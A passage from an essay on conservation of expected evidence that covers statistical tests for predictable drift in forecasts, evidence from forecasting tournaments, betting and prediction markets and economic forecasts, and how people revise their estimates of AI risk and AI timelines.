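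A reasoner can satisfy the averaging rule without any insight into where its thinking will lead. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments about it. Unlike a logical inductor, which relies on methods that have predicted well before, the algorithm would use only the arguments it is given.

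Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits, it is 78. A fall of 12 is consistent with a good first estimate, because the sum of twenty random digits typically misses 90 by about 13, and nothing in the starting information favoured a fall over a rise.

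Christiano and colleagues think such an algorithm should not be able to predict its own errors. In one version of this principle, its present estimate should equal its prediction of the estimate it would give after more arguments. In a further version, its error should not be correlated with any estimate it has already made. Nora meets the first condition but not the second, because she expects to overreact.

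However, an algorithm could pass the first test "by fiat", by repeating its present estimate whenever someone asked it to predict its later one. Similarly, a person who is asked what she will think after a week's reflection can give today's figure and look perfectly consistent, even if that much reflection always makes her more pessimistic.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a stricter test, which requires the errors in the estimates to average zero over many similar problems. For one family of problems, they show that probably no efficient algorithm can compute a suitable estimate of a simple form. For another, an estimator that passed the test sometimes gave negative estimates for quantities that must be positive. They conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, asks whether such an algorithm should behave like an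 ordinary expectation at all.

### Sampling one's own deliberation

A reasoner that can run its deliberation more than once can estimate where it will lead. Language models can do this easily because their reasoning usually involves some randomness, so separate runs on one question can reach different conclusions. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.3 when it answers immediately, but five separate runs of longer reasoning end at 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap from 0.3 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model has good reason to trust the longer reasoning, it should now give 0.6. Keeping 0.3 would be like keeping the 30% forecast for the bridge when you know that next month's better-informed forecast will be higher.

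Each run takes time and computing power, and halving the standard error requires four times as many runs. The table shows how much worse the model's expected Brier score would be than if it published 0.6, assuming 0.6 is the right probability and the differences between runs are noise.

| What the model publishes | Average added Brier score |
|---|---|
| Its immediate answer, 0.3 | 0.090 |
| The conclusion of one run | 0.025 |
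| The average of five runs | 0.005 |
| The average of twenty runs | 0.001 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first run. Twenty runs make sense only if the decision is important or the runs disagree a lot.

Averaging the runs is wrong if the model can identify some as better than others. If four runs guess the sixth decimal of the square root of 101 and the fifth calculates it, the model should use the fifth run's answer. Likewise, if each run finds a different good argument, considering all the arguments together is better than averaging the conclusions drawn from each separately.

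Repetition also can't remove a bias that all the runs share. If reasoning tends to make the model more confident in its first guess, a thousand runs will only give a precise estimate of a distorted opinion. Researchers have tried to measure this tendency. Briggs's correction for expected distortion applies here too. Suppose that on earlier questions of this kind, the event happened only half the time when the runs averaged 0.6. The model should then move from 0.3 to 0.5.

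People can't easily repeat their own deliberation, because they remember the first attempt. Someone with a hard decision can ask several colleagues who think much as she does to work through it separately, or look up how far her estimates moved when she thought longer about similar questions. A reliable forecast of where more thought would lead would take less effort than either, for her or for a language model, but she would need to check it against where longer thought had actually led.

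## Do people's forecasts move in predictable directions?

People's forecasts often move in predictable directions, but usually by small amounts and not always the same way. To test for this, researchers need records of people giving probabilities for the same claims more than once. They check whether anything a forecaster knew when she made one forecast helps predict how she next changes it. Nothing she knew should help if she is coherent and right about what evidence to expect.

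### Regressing the change

The simplest check is to average all the changes. If forecasts rise by three points a month on average, they start too low. But drifts in opposite directions can cancel, leaving an average of zero. Suppose 100 forecasts start at 80% and another 100 start at 20%. A month later, the first group averages 74% and the second averages 26%. The average change is zero, yet anyone who knew the pattern could have predicted that high forecasts would fall and low ones would rise.

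A regression picks up this pattern. The researcher fits the line

change = a + b × (earlier credence)

and in this example gets a = 0.1 and b = −0.2. If credences form a martingale, a and b should both be zero, apart from chance. A negative slope b means that forecasts start out too spread out and later draw together. A positive slope means that the more confident a forecast is, the more it tends to rise. He and colleagues use the same slope in their Martingale Score for language models.

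The researcher can also use the earlier change as the predictor instead of the earlier credence. A positive slope then means that changes tend to continue, as they would if forecasters absorbed news gradually, while a negative slope means that they tend to reverse. Any information the forecaster had when she gave the earlier credence can serve as a predictor, and its slope should be zero. No data set is large enough to test everything she knew, so the findings depend partly on which drifts researchers look for.

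### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compare how much people change their minds with how much certainty they gain by doing so. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

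The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

When the forecast is p, the factor 2p − 1 is known, and by conservation of expected evidence the forecaster expects q to equal p on average. The right-hand side therefore averages zero. Adding up the steps extends the result to any number of changes.

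Suppose a woman raises her forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. Her movement is 0.09, and her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also 0.09. If she then returns to 0.5, her total movement doubles to 0.18, but her uncertainty is back to 0.25. One such reversal is not unusual, because evidence can conflict. But if her forecast keeps moving back and forth without her becoming more certain, she is probably reacting to weak evidence.

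For a question that gets settled, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement over the whole record is the initial p(1 − p). In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone about to watch two coin tosses has a credence of 25% in two heads. If the first toss is tails, her credence drops to zero, for a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, her credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, or 0.25 × 0.75.

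A single forecast record can contain enough movement to be suspicious. For a question that starts at 50%, a coherent forecaster's expected total movement is 0.25, so by Markov's inequality the chance of a total of 5 or more is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the 5% cutoff is below 2.07, and their calculations suggest it is about 1.31, or roughly seven round trips between 50% and 80%. There is no matching lower limit, because a coherent forecaster's total movement can be tiny. When only a rare event would count against a claim, for example, she may edge up from 50% to 100% a little each day the event doesn't happen.

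The right-hand side of the equation also shows which drifts this test can detect. It is positive when a credence moves toward 50% and negative when it moves away, so excess movement is a tendency to drift back toward 50%. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 20%, the excess is 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 per forecast. If p is exactly 0.5, the right-hand side is zero whatever q is. A forecaster who went from 50% to 80% on every question would therefore pass this test while clearly violating conservation. The researcher would need to average her changes to detect the violation.

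### How a coherent forecaster can fail

Conservation applies to the average credence a forecaster expects to have later, but a researcher can only measure the average of the credences she actually ends up with. The bridge forecaster from earlier thought there was a 40% chance of a pass. If 70% of such bridges actually pass, her credence after inspections will average 0.45 instead of 0.30, even though she conditionalized perfectly every time and was only wrong about how strict the inspectors are. The tests therefore jointly check her coherence and the accuracy of her expectations.

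An incoherent forecaster can also do well on one measure. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone forgets all her earlier evidence and bases each forecast only on the latest sign. She can be perfectly calibrated, but she fails the movement test badly because her credence never stops swinging.

Noise in the reports causes a different problem. If a forecast was too high by accident, the next one will probably be lower, even if the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed. Suppose true credences vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each report adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The regression on the earlier credence will then have a slope of

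−0.1² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = −0.2,

which is the slope in the example where forecasts of 80% fell to 74%. Noise alone could have produced that whole pattern. One remedy is to ask for the first credence twice, use one answer as the earlier credence in the regression, and measure the change from the other. This works only if the two errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who remember their first answer.

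When each change in a forecast is regressed on the previous change, an error in the middle report pushes the two changes in opposite directions. If opinions never move and the reports are noisy, successive changes will have a correlation of −0.5. The movement test is more robust to noise. Noise adds twice its variance to the movement in each step. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, this raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction from 1 to only 1.02 when 95% of the reports of a 50% credence fell within a 10-point range, and to 1.08 when the range was 20 points. Rounding to the nearest five points changed the ratio slightly, sometimes up and sometimes down. Augenblick and Rabin add that random swings in a person's actual opinions, as opposed to her reports, should count against her in the test.

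Samples can also contain much less information than their size suggests. Fifty questions about the same election may all depend on one national swing. If the changes in their forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the 50 questions give about as much information about the average drift as three independent ones. Forecasts of a single event by a thousand people all depend on the same outcome, so adding forecasters can't make up for a lack of events.

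Finally, the researcher has to keep the questions that were settled early. Dropping them would leave a one-sided record, like the volcanologist's forecasts with the eruption years removed.

### What belief data can refute

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) considers a researcher who knows exactly what a large group of identical people believed before and after receiving evidence, but not what evidence they expected. If there are finitely many possibilities and the group initially gave each of them some chance, any pattern of later credences is still consistent with conditionalization. The data would refute conditionalization only if people started to believe in something they had completely ruled out.

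In Molavi's example, everyone starts at 50%, then a quarter of the group move to 80% and the rest become certain. Nobody's credence falls, but this can be consistent with the theorem if they all thought they might see refuting evidence that then never appeared. Suppose they all thought beforehand that there was a 31.25% chance of evidence that would take them to 80%, a 25% chance of evidence that would make them certain, and a 43.75% chance of evidence that would refute the claim. Their expected credence was then 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.5, as the theorem requires.

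The average later credence has to equal the earlier one only if people also have correct beliefs about how likely each piece of evidence is. Molavi compares this with a weaker assumption from the economists Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv. Under their assumption, people may misjudge the probabilities but expect only evidence that could actually occur. The earlier credence then has to lie strictly between the lowest and highest later ones, unless nobody's credence moves. The group in the example fails this requirement, since 50% is below 80%.

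A failed test therefore shows that people either don't conditionalize or, like the simulated interest-rate forecasters of Farmer and colleagues, are wrong about what evidence to expect. The second explanation becomes harder to believe the more often the same drift recurs, because people who have seen it on 200 questions have had a chance to correct their expectations. A researcher can also ask people in advance what they expect to believe later, which removes the freedom that Molavi's proof relies on.

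### Different errors leave different traces

Augenblick and Rabin describe four common errors with one formula. In log-odds, the new credence is

α × (old log-odds) + β × (weight of the new evidence).

Here α is the weight a forecaster gives to her prior opinion, and β is the weight she gives to new evidence. A conditionalizer has α = β = 1. Base-rate neglect is an α below 1, because the forecaster gives too little weight to what she already knew. Confirmation bias can be modeled as an α above 1, because she exaggerates the opinion she already holds. Overreaction is a β above 1, and underreaction is a β below 1.

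Suppose each forecaster starts with a credence of 20% in a claim and sees a sign that is right 80% of the time. The sign has a 32% chance of favoring the claim. The table shows what happens if the relevant weight is doubled or halved.

| Forecaster | Credence after a favorable sign | Credence after an unfavorable sign | Average | Movement minus fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalizer | 50% | 6% | 20% | 0 |
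| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 67% | 11% | 29% | +0.053 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% | 2% | 27% | +0.040 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% | 2% | 7% | −0.075 |
| Sluggish updating (β = 0.5) | 33% | 11% | 18% | −0.011 |

Base-rate neglect and overreaction both pull the average toward 50%, while confirmation bias and sluggish updating push it away. The movement test alone can't distinguish the two errors in each pair, but a researcher who knows what a conditionalizer would have thought can tell them apart over a long series of signs. Someone who neglects base rates moves more than a conditionalizer but ends up less certain, because she keeps underweighting old evidence. Someone who overreacts also moves more, but ends up too certain. Strong confirmation bias leads to less movement and too much certainty, since the forecaster follows her first sign whatever comes later. A sluggish forecaster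 moves too little and remains too uncertain.

Some of these errors are also easier to detect than others. In simulations with 20 signs, Augenblick and Rabin found that giving past opinion 75% of its proper weight raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction to 2.44. Giving new evidence 75% of its proper weight lowered the ratio to 0.73. Exaggerating past opinion by 25% lowered it only to 0.90, so mild confirmation bias could easily go unnoticed.

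Some sluggish forecasters catch up late. Suppose the evidence supports a move from 0.5 to 0.8, and a forecaster goes to 0.65 today and 0.8 tomorrow. Her movement is 0.045, half the fall in her uncertainty, and her first change predicts her second. Regressing each change on the previous one works well for detecting this error, or an overreaction that the forecaster corrects the next day. It works less well when she weighs evidence wrongly and never corrects the error. With 100 simulated records in which forecasters gave new evidence 85% of its proper weight, the movement test detected the problem 63% of the time and the regression 14%. When the forecasters started at 60% but should have started at 50%, averaging the changes detected the error 52% of the time and the movement test 6%.

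People can make several errors at once. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) found that people's log-odds shrank toward zero between signs, as in base-rate neglect, but that they also overreacted to informative signs and gave extra weight to those that agreed with their current opinion. The experiment did not support its original hypothesis that uninformative story details would strengthen existing beliefs.

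### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2014. The organizers recruited volunteers through scientific and professional societies, research centers and alumni associations, and asked them to keep updating their probabilities for world events. The data contain 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 events. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, or 0.0137 per change, a gap of more than four standard errors. Forecasts of 80% would show the same excess if the forecasts that followed them averaged 77.7%.

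About 64% of the forecasters had excess movement, and those who had it in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second. The correlation between a person's scores in the two halves was 0.23, and it rose to 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. Augenblick and Rabin consider noise an unlikely explanation, because random errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points at a credence of 50% to produce this much movement. That seems large, but the organizers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so some may have been careless. Carelessness could be as stable a trait as overreaction, so the correlations don't rule it out.

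They found the opposite pattern in the baseball website FanGraphs, which estimates a team's chance of winning after each play from the results of similar situations in earlier games. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little. One possible reason is that baseball had changed since the earlier games. Another is that the algorithm groups situations by features like the current score, without using how the game reached that point. If teams leading 2–0 always won and teams leading 2–1 won 75% of the time, the forecast could fall from 100% to 75% when the trailing team scored, whereas a conditionalizer's forecast can never fall from 100%.

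Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closest to passing the test. In more than 7 million observations from about 286,000 sporting events, movement was 4.6% too high, and only 1.2% too high once Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades. However, bettors overreacted early in a game and underreacted late, and these errors partly cancelled in the average.

### Weak and strong evidence

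A likely explanation is that people treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler tested this in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021). They told 500 people that two possibilities were equally likely, then gave them a signal of known reliability. They used 16 levels of reliability. Because they controlled the evidence, they could compare each person's answer with the correct one instead of inferring errors from a drift in their forecasts.

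People changed their estimates too much when the sign was right less than 60% of the time, and too little when it was right more than two thirds of the time. The switch from overreacting to underreacting came at about 64%. People treated the weakest signs as about twice as strong as they were. On the curve the researchers fitted to the answers, a sign that should move someone from 50% to 51% moves her to about 52%, while one that should move her to 90% moves her to only about 83%.

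This may explain why psychologists long regarded underreaction as the normal error. Augenblick and colleagues looked at a survey of 21 earlier papers, and none of the more than 500 experimental conditions used a sign that was right less than 60% of the time. In their own experiment, people with lower scores on a test of careful reasoning made larger errors in both directions, and errors shrank with practice. When people could buy signs, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

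To study people with more at stake, the researchers used over 5 million sports bets and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They could not observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left until the outcome as a stand-in. News about a share index is usually weak evidence of its value in three months but strong evidence of its value tomorrow. In both markets, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty early on and fell short of it near the end. For the options, the switch happened about two weeks before expiry. Option prices are an imperfect measure of belief because they also reflect how much traders dislike risk. Sports bets have less of this problem and show the same pattern.

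The finding also means that which way someone's forecast drifts next may depend on the kind of evidence that has moved it. A person who has gone from 50% to 70% through a long series of minor news stories has probably gone too far, while someone who made the same move because of one decisive report probably hasn't gone far enough.

### Economic forecasts

Economists have long records of forecasts, but mostly of quantities such as next year's inflation. The movement test works on these only if the researcher also knows how uncertain the forecaster was each time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, some coherent forecaster would be very likely to produce it, because she may have seen a small chance of an enormous value that never came. Economists usually run regressions instead.

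*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) found that revisions to economic forecasts tended to be followed by revisions in the same direction. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) regressed the error in the average forecast of a panel of professionals on the latest revision to that average. For US inflation, the slope was about 1.2. When the average forecast had just risen by one point, inflation tended to come in 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the average had moved less than halfway. But *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) ran the regression on individual forecasters and found a negative slope for most of the variables it studied, which means that forecasters who raised their own forecasts tended to raise them too far.

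Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, but it will be 3%. Each forecaster gets a private hint, which equals the true figure plus an error of her own. If these errors are typically as large as the surprises in inflation, she should move halfway to her hint. The errors cancel across the group, so the average hint is 3% and the average forecast is 2.5%. The average forecast is too low even though nobody made a mistake, because each forecaster rightly discounted her own hint and couldn't see the others'.

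Now suppose they all overreact and move 70% of the way to their hints. The average forecast is 2.7%, which is still too low, so its revisions still predict errors in the same direction. But a forecaster whose hint was 4% moves to 3.4%, which is too high. Over many such rounds, the slope is about 0.43 for the average forecast and about −0.29 for individual forecasts.

Conservation of expected evidence applies to a single reasoner, so a predictable drift in a crowd's average forecast is not evidence that any member is updating wrongly. An outsider who can see the average can still make use of the drift. Predictable revisions by an individual are more troubling, because a forecaster knows her own past revisions and could correct for the pattern. But forecasters who are still learning how the economy works can also produce such patterns, as Farmer and colleagues showed for interest rates.

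### Recent evidence from prediction markets

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, should have less drift, because anyone who can foresee a price change can profit from it. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign and concluded that the prices were inefficient. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, prices for identical contracts diverged between exchanges, and the share of markets that predicted outcomes better than chance ranged from 93% on PredictIt to 67% on Polymarket. DL News reports that 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets had negative serial correlation, meaning that price changes tended to reverse the next day.

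The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. With only five weeks of data, the usual estimate of serial correlation averages slightly below zero even when there is none, so about 57% of markets would have a negative estimate by chance. If the reported figure counts every market with an estimate below zero, it is close to what a martingale would produce. Prices that bounce between buyers' and sellers' offers would also create some negative correlation, for the same reason that noisy reports do. The gaps between exchanges are harder to dismiss, because two different prices for the same contract can't both be right.

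In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) found Polymarket's prices fairly accurate. On 293 questions, the median price had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.195 for the best language model they tested. They selected heavily traded markets and left out sports, cryptocurrency and weather, so prices in thinly traded markets might be less accurate. Even accurate prices can drift predictably, which would matter for the benchmark because its scoring method assumes they don't. The benchmark scores language models on whether they can identify events that will move a market's price.

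Some prices do seem to drift away from 50%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. Such prices must eventually move in a predictable direction on average, because every contract ends at 0% or 100%. If events priced at 70% happen 75% of the time, those prices will rise by an average of five points before the markets close. Forecasts in the forecasting tournament drifted the other way, toward 50%.

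Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analyzed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports games. Prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so near expiry. A trader who wants to know whether a price will drift therefore needs to know the time remaining as well as the subject, and a single figure for the whole market can be misleading.

Market prices can also help predict how other forecasts will change. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares Kalshi's temperature markets with the NBM, a weather forecast that updates every hour. When the two differed by a typical 1.49°F, the NBM's next update moved about 0.06°F toward the market. A typical NBM revision of 0.43°F moved the market by only about 0.02°F. The hourly effect is small, but someone who follows both can partly foresee the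 NBM's revisions. This doesn't make the NBM incoherent, because traders may know things that it leaves out, and someone who sees only the weather forecast can't anticipate the change.

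## Should someone who expects to worry more about AI later worry more now?

Someone who expects to worry more about AI later should worry more now if she trusts her later judgment and expects her credence in a catastrophe to be higher on average. Thinking that it will probably rise is not enough. Joe Carlsmith discussed this question in a 2023 essay, "Predictable updating about AI risk". He had noticed that whenever a company released a much better AI model, many people became more afraid of what AI might one day do. That is reasonable for people who hadn't expected the progress, but Carlsmith had expected it and became more afraid too.

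### Head and gut

Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about the risk in 2013. The arguments later persuaded him, but he couldn't picture the danger the way he could picture nuclear war, and for years he took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. By 2023 he trusted this feeling less, because it had often failed to reflect things he already knew. In 2022 a friend remarked that AI agents would soon be living in simulated worlds, and Carlsmith agreed. The next April he read about an experiment with 25 AI agents in a village like the ones in the computer game *The Sims*, and felt more inclined to think that he lived in a simulation himself. But he would already have thought it very likely that someone would run such an experiment, so the news should hardly have changed his view.

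Writing in 2023, Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". She will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her credence now should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But the scary case doesn't feel very scary in advance, so she may guess 20% for it instead of 50%. That would give her an overall credence of 18%, which is 24 points below the average credence she will later hold.

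Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply that he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8% if such AI arrived. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would suggest if machines were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

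This reasoning assumes that the later fear is a good guide. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a phobia of flying. She knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but she should ignore this. He generally trusts his later self about AI because that self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgment call. Someone who trusts the fear only partly can apply Briggs's correction for expected distortion. If she thinks panic would account for 10 percentage points of the 50% she will feel in front of GPT-6, her probability now should be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 34%.

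Carlsmith adds that anyone who would defer to a more frightened future self must also defer to a calmer one. I'm less sure this rule can be applied mechanically, because he also observes that when a predicted advance arrives, people sometimes stay calm only because the rest of their lives look the same.

 

### How worried a sceptic can expect to become

The p/q limit, which follows from Ville's theorem, constrains people who give very low probabilities the most. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should think she has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If she also thinks GPT-6 is more likely than not to be impressive, then seeing an impressive GPT-6 can at most double her credence, to 0.00004%.

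Another sceptic might say she will keep her estimate below 0.1% until the argument appears in a leading journal. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening within ten years, and that it would raise her estimate to 2%, this possibility alone requires her estimate to be at least 0.2% today. The same reasoning applies in reverse to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe.

These limits apply only if the number is a real credence, and very small numbers often aren't. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), respondents in an earlier survey by the same institute gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000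 times lower. Someone with coherent beliefs who put the chance at 1 in 15 million would be almost certain never to reach 5%, but changing the answer format seems to be enough to produce a gap that large. Thorstad has since called his own figure too generous and doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all.

Moods cause a similar difficulty. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument seems far-fetched. If a coherent person's credence is 20%, the chance that it ever reaches 30% is at most two thirds, and the chance that it then falls back to 20% is at most seven eighths. The chance of ten such round trips is at most 0.5%, so anyone who expects to swing like this every few weeks is not responding to evidence. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at the survey group AI Impacts, suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to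 keep only some of the considerations in mind at a time. In that case, an average over many days is probably a better estimate than today's figure.

### More worried first, less worried later

Like Lewis, Carlsmith thinks people should generally expect to become more confident in what they already believe. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance and is about to see evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. The evidence has a 74% chance of lowering their credence to about 3% and a 26% chance of raising it to about 31%. A sceptic should therefore usually expect to grow calmer, and Carlsmith asks sceptics whether they actually expect this.

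He also describes an exception that he got from Grace. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. If there is, she thinks it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. So she now gives herself an 8% chance of dying. She is 80% sure that she will see no sign after a mile and will raise her estimate to 10%, even though she thinks she will probably survive.

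Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but probably harmless is in a similar position. She can expect to grow somewhat more worried as evidence accumulates that it is coming, and then to relax if it turns out to be safe. However, the rise has a limit. Confirmation that the technology was coming could raise Carlsmith's estimate only from 5% to 7.7%, so it can't explain why he more than doubled that estimate.

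The example also depends on her learning nothing early about the size of the waterfall. If, at the one-mile mark, she can also listen for a roar that tells big from small 80% of the time, her prospects look quite different:

| At the one-mile mark | Probability | Credence in dying |
|---|---|---|
| Sign: no waterfall | 20% | 0% |
| No sign, sounds small | 59% | 3% |
| No sign, sounds big | 21% | 31% |

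The average is still 8%, but now there is a 79% chance that she will be less worried. A person who expects her fear of AI to rise for a while must therefore think that she will learn little from early systems about how dangerous later ones will be. Carlsmith expects at least some clues, and criticizes a fellow worrier who would accept observations as reasons for concern but only theoretical arguments as reasons for comfort.

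### The record of AI forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether people have revised their forecasts about AI in a predictable direction. It compares surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were also asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, and how likely HLMI's long-run effect is to be extremely bad, such as human extinction, assuming that HLMI will exist at some point.

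| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for the arrival of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but researchers did not become more worried about its effects. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Respondents answered this question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so greater confidence that it is coming should not change their answers.

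Forecasts on Metaculus shifted more. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that in 2023 the crowd expected a weak form of general AI in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than it had in early 2020. Another Metaculus question is about when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

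In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how large AI's impact would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of participants moved by no more than a point, 15% rose by more than that, and 11% fell by more. If each person who moved by more than a point had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five.

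Some well-known forecasters have reversed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post from April 2026, collects dated forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most purely cognitive work better and more cheaply than people. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, most of those who changed their forecasts, including the Metaculus crowd, moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again. Forecasters defined AGI differently, and the post rounds forecasts to four dates, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

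Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of those who reversed. He pushed his dates back in 2025, but then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The automated coder milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates but little overall change.

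The newest revision is much larger. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Until then, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

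### What a run of revisions shows

A forecaster's median date can drift even if she makes no mistake, because conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities and not to medians. If she thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, her median will always be about 23 years away, so it moves a year later each year that AGI doesn't arrive. At that rate, a median of 2061 in 2016 would have become 2067 by 2022. The researchers' median stayed near 2060, so they may have been revising toward earlier dates even though their answers seemed stable. Asking each time for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year, such as 2050, would avoid this problem.

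A trend may also come from a change in who answers. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, found a median of 2040, two decades earlier than the 2016 figure. The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, so the gap doesn't by itself show that experts pushed their dates back. Surveying the same people again avoids this problem. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, found no significant change from 2016 overall, but the people who answered both times had moved from 2062 to 2076.

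The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions in the old and new venues, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the 13-year shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That bias could make every median too early, but it would produce a trend only if it grew over time.

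The wording of a question can change a forecast more than several years of news. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by set years put it 34 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert considered such agreement 80% likely. Without that assumption, a person with both opinions would give AGI a 50% chance by about 2057. Lifland and colleagues also changed their question in August 2026, when they began to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Researchers can measure the effect of such a change by giving the old and new wordings to random halves of the same sample.

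The way a survey is analysed can also change its median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must use judgment both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a preprint, notes that AI Impacts first reported the 2022 median as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. This one-year correction is as large as the whole change in the median between 2016 and 2022.

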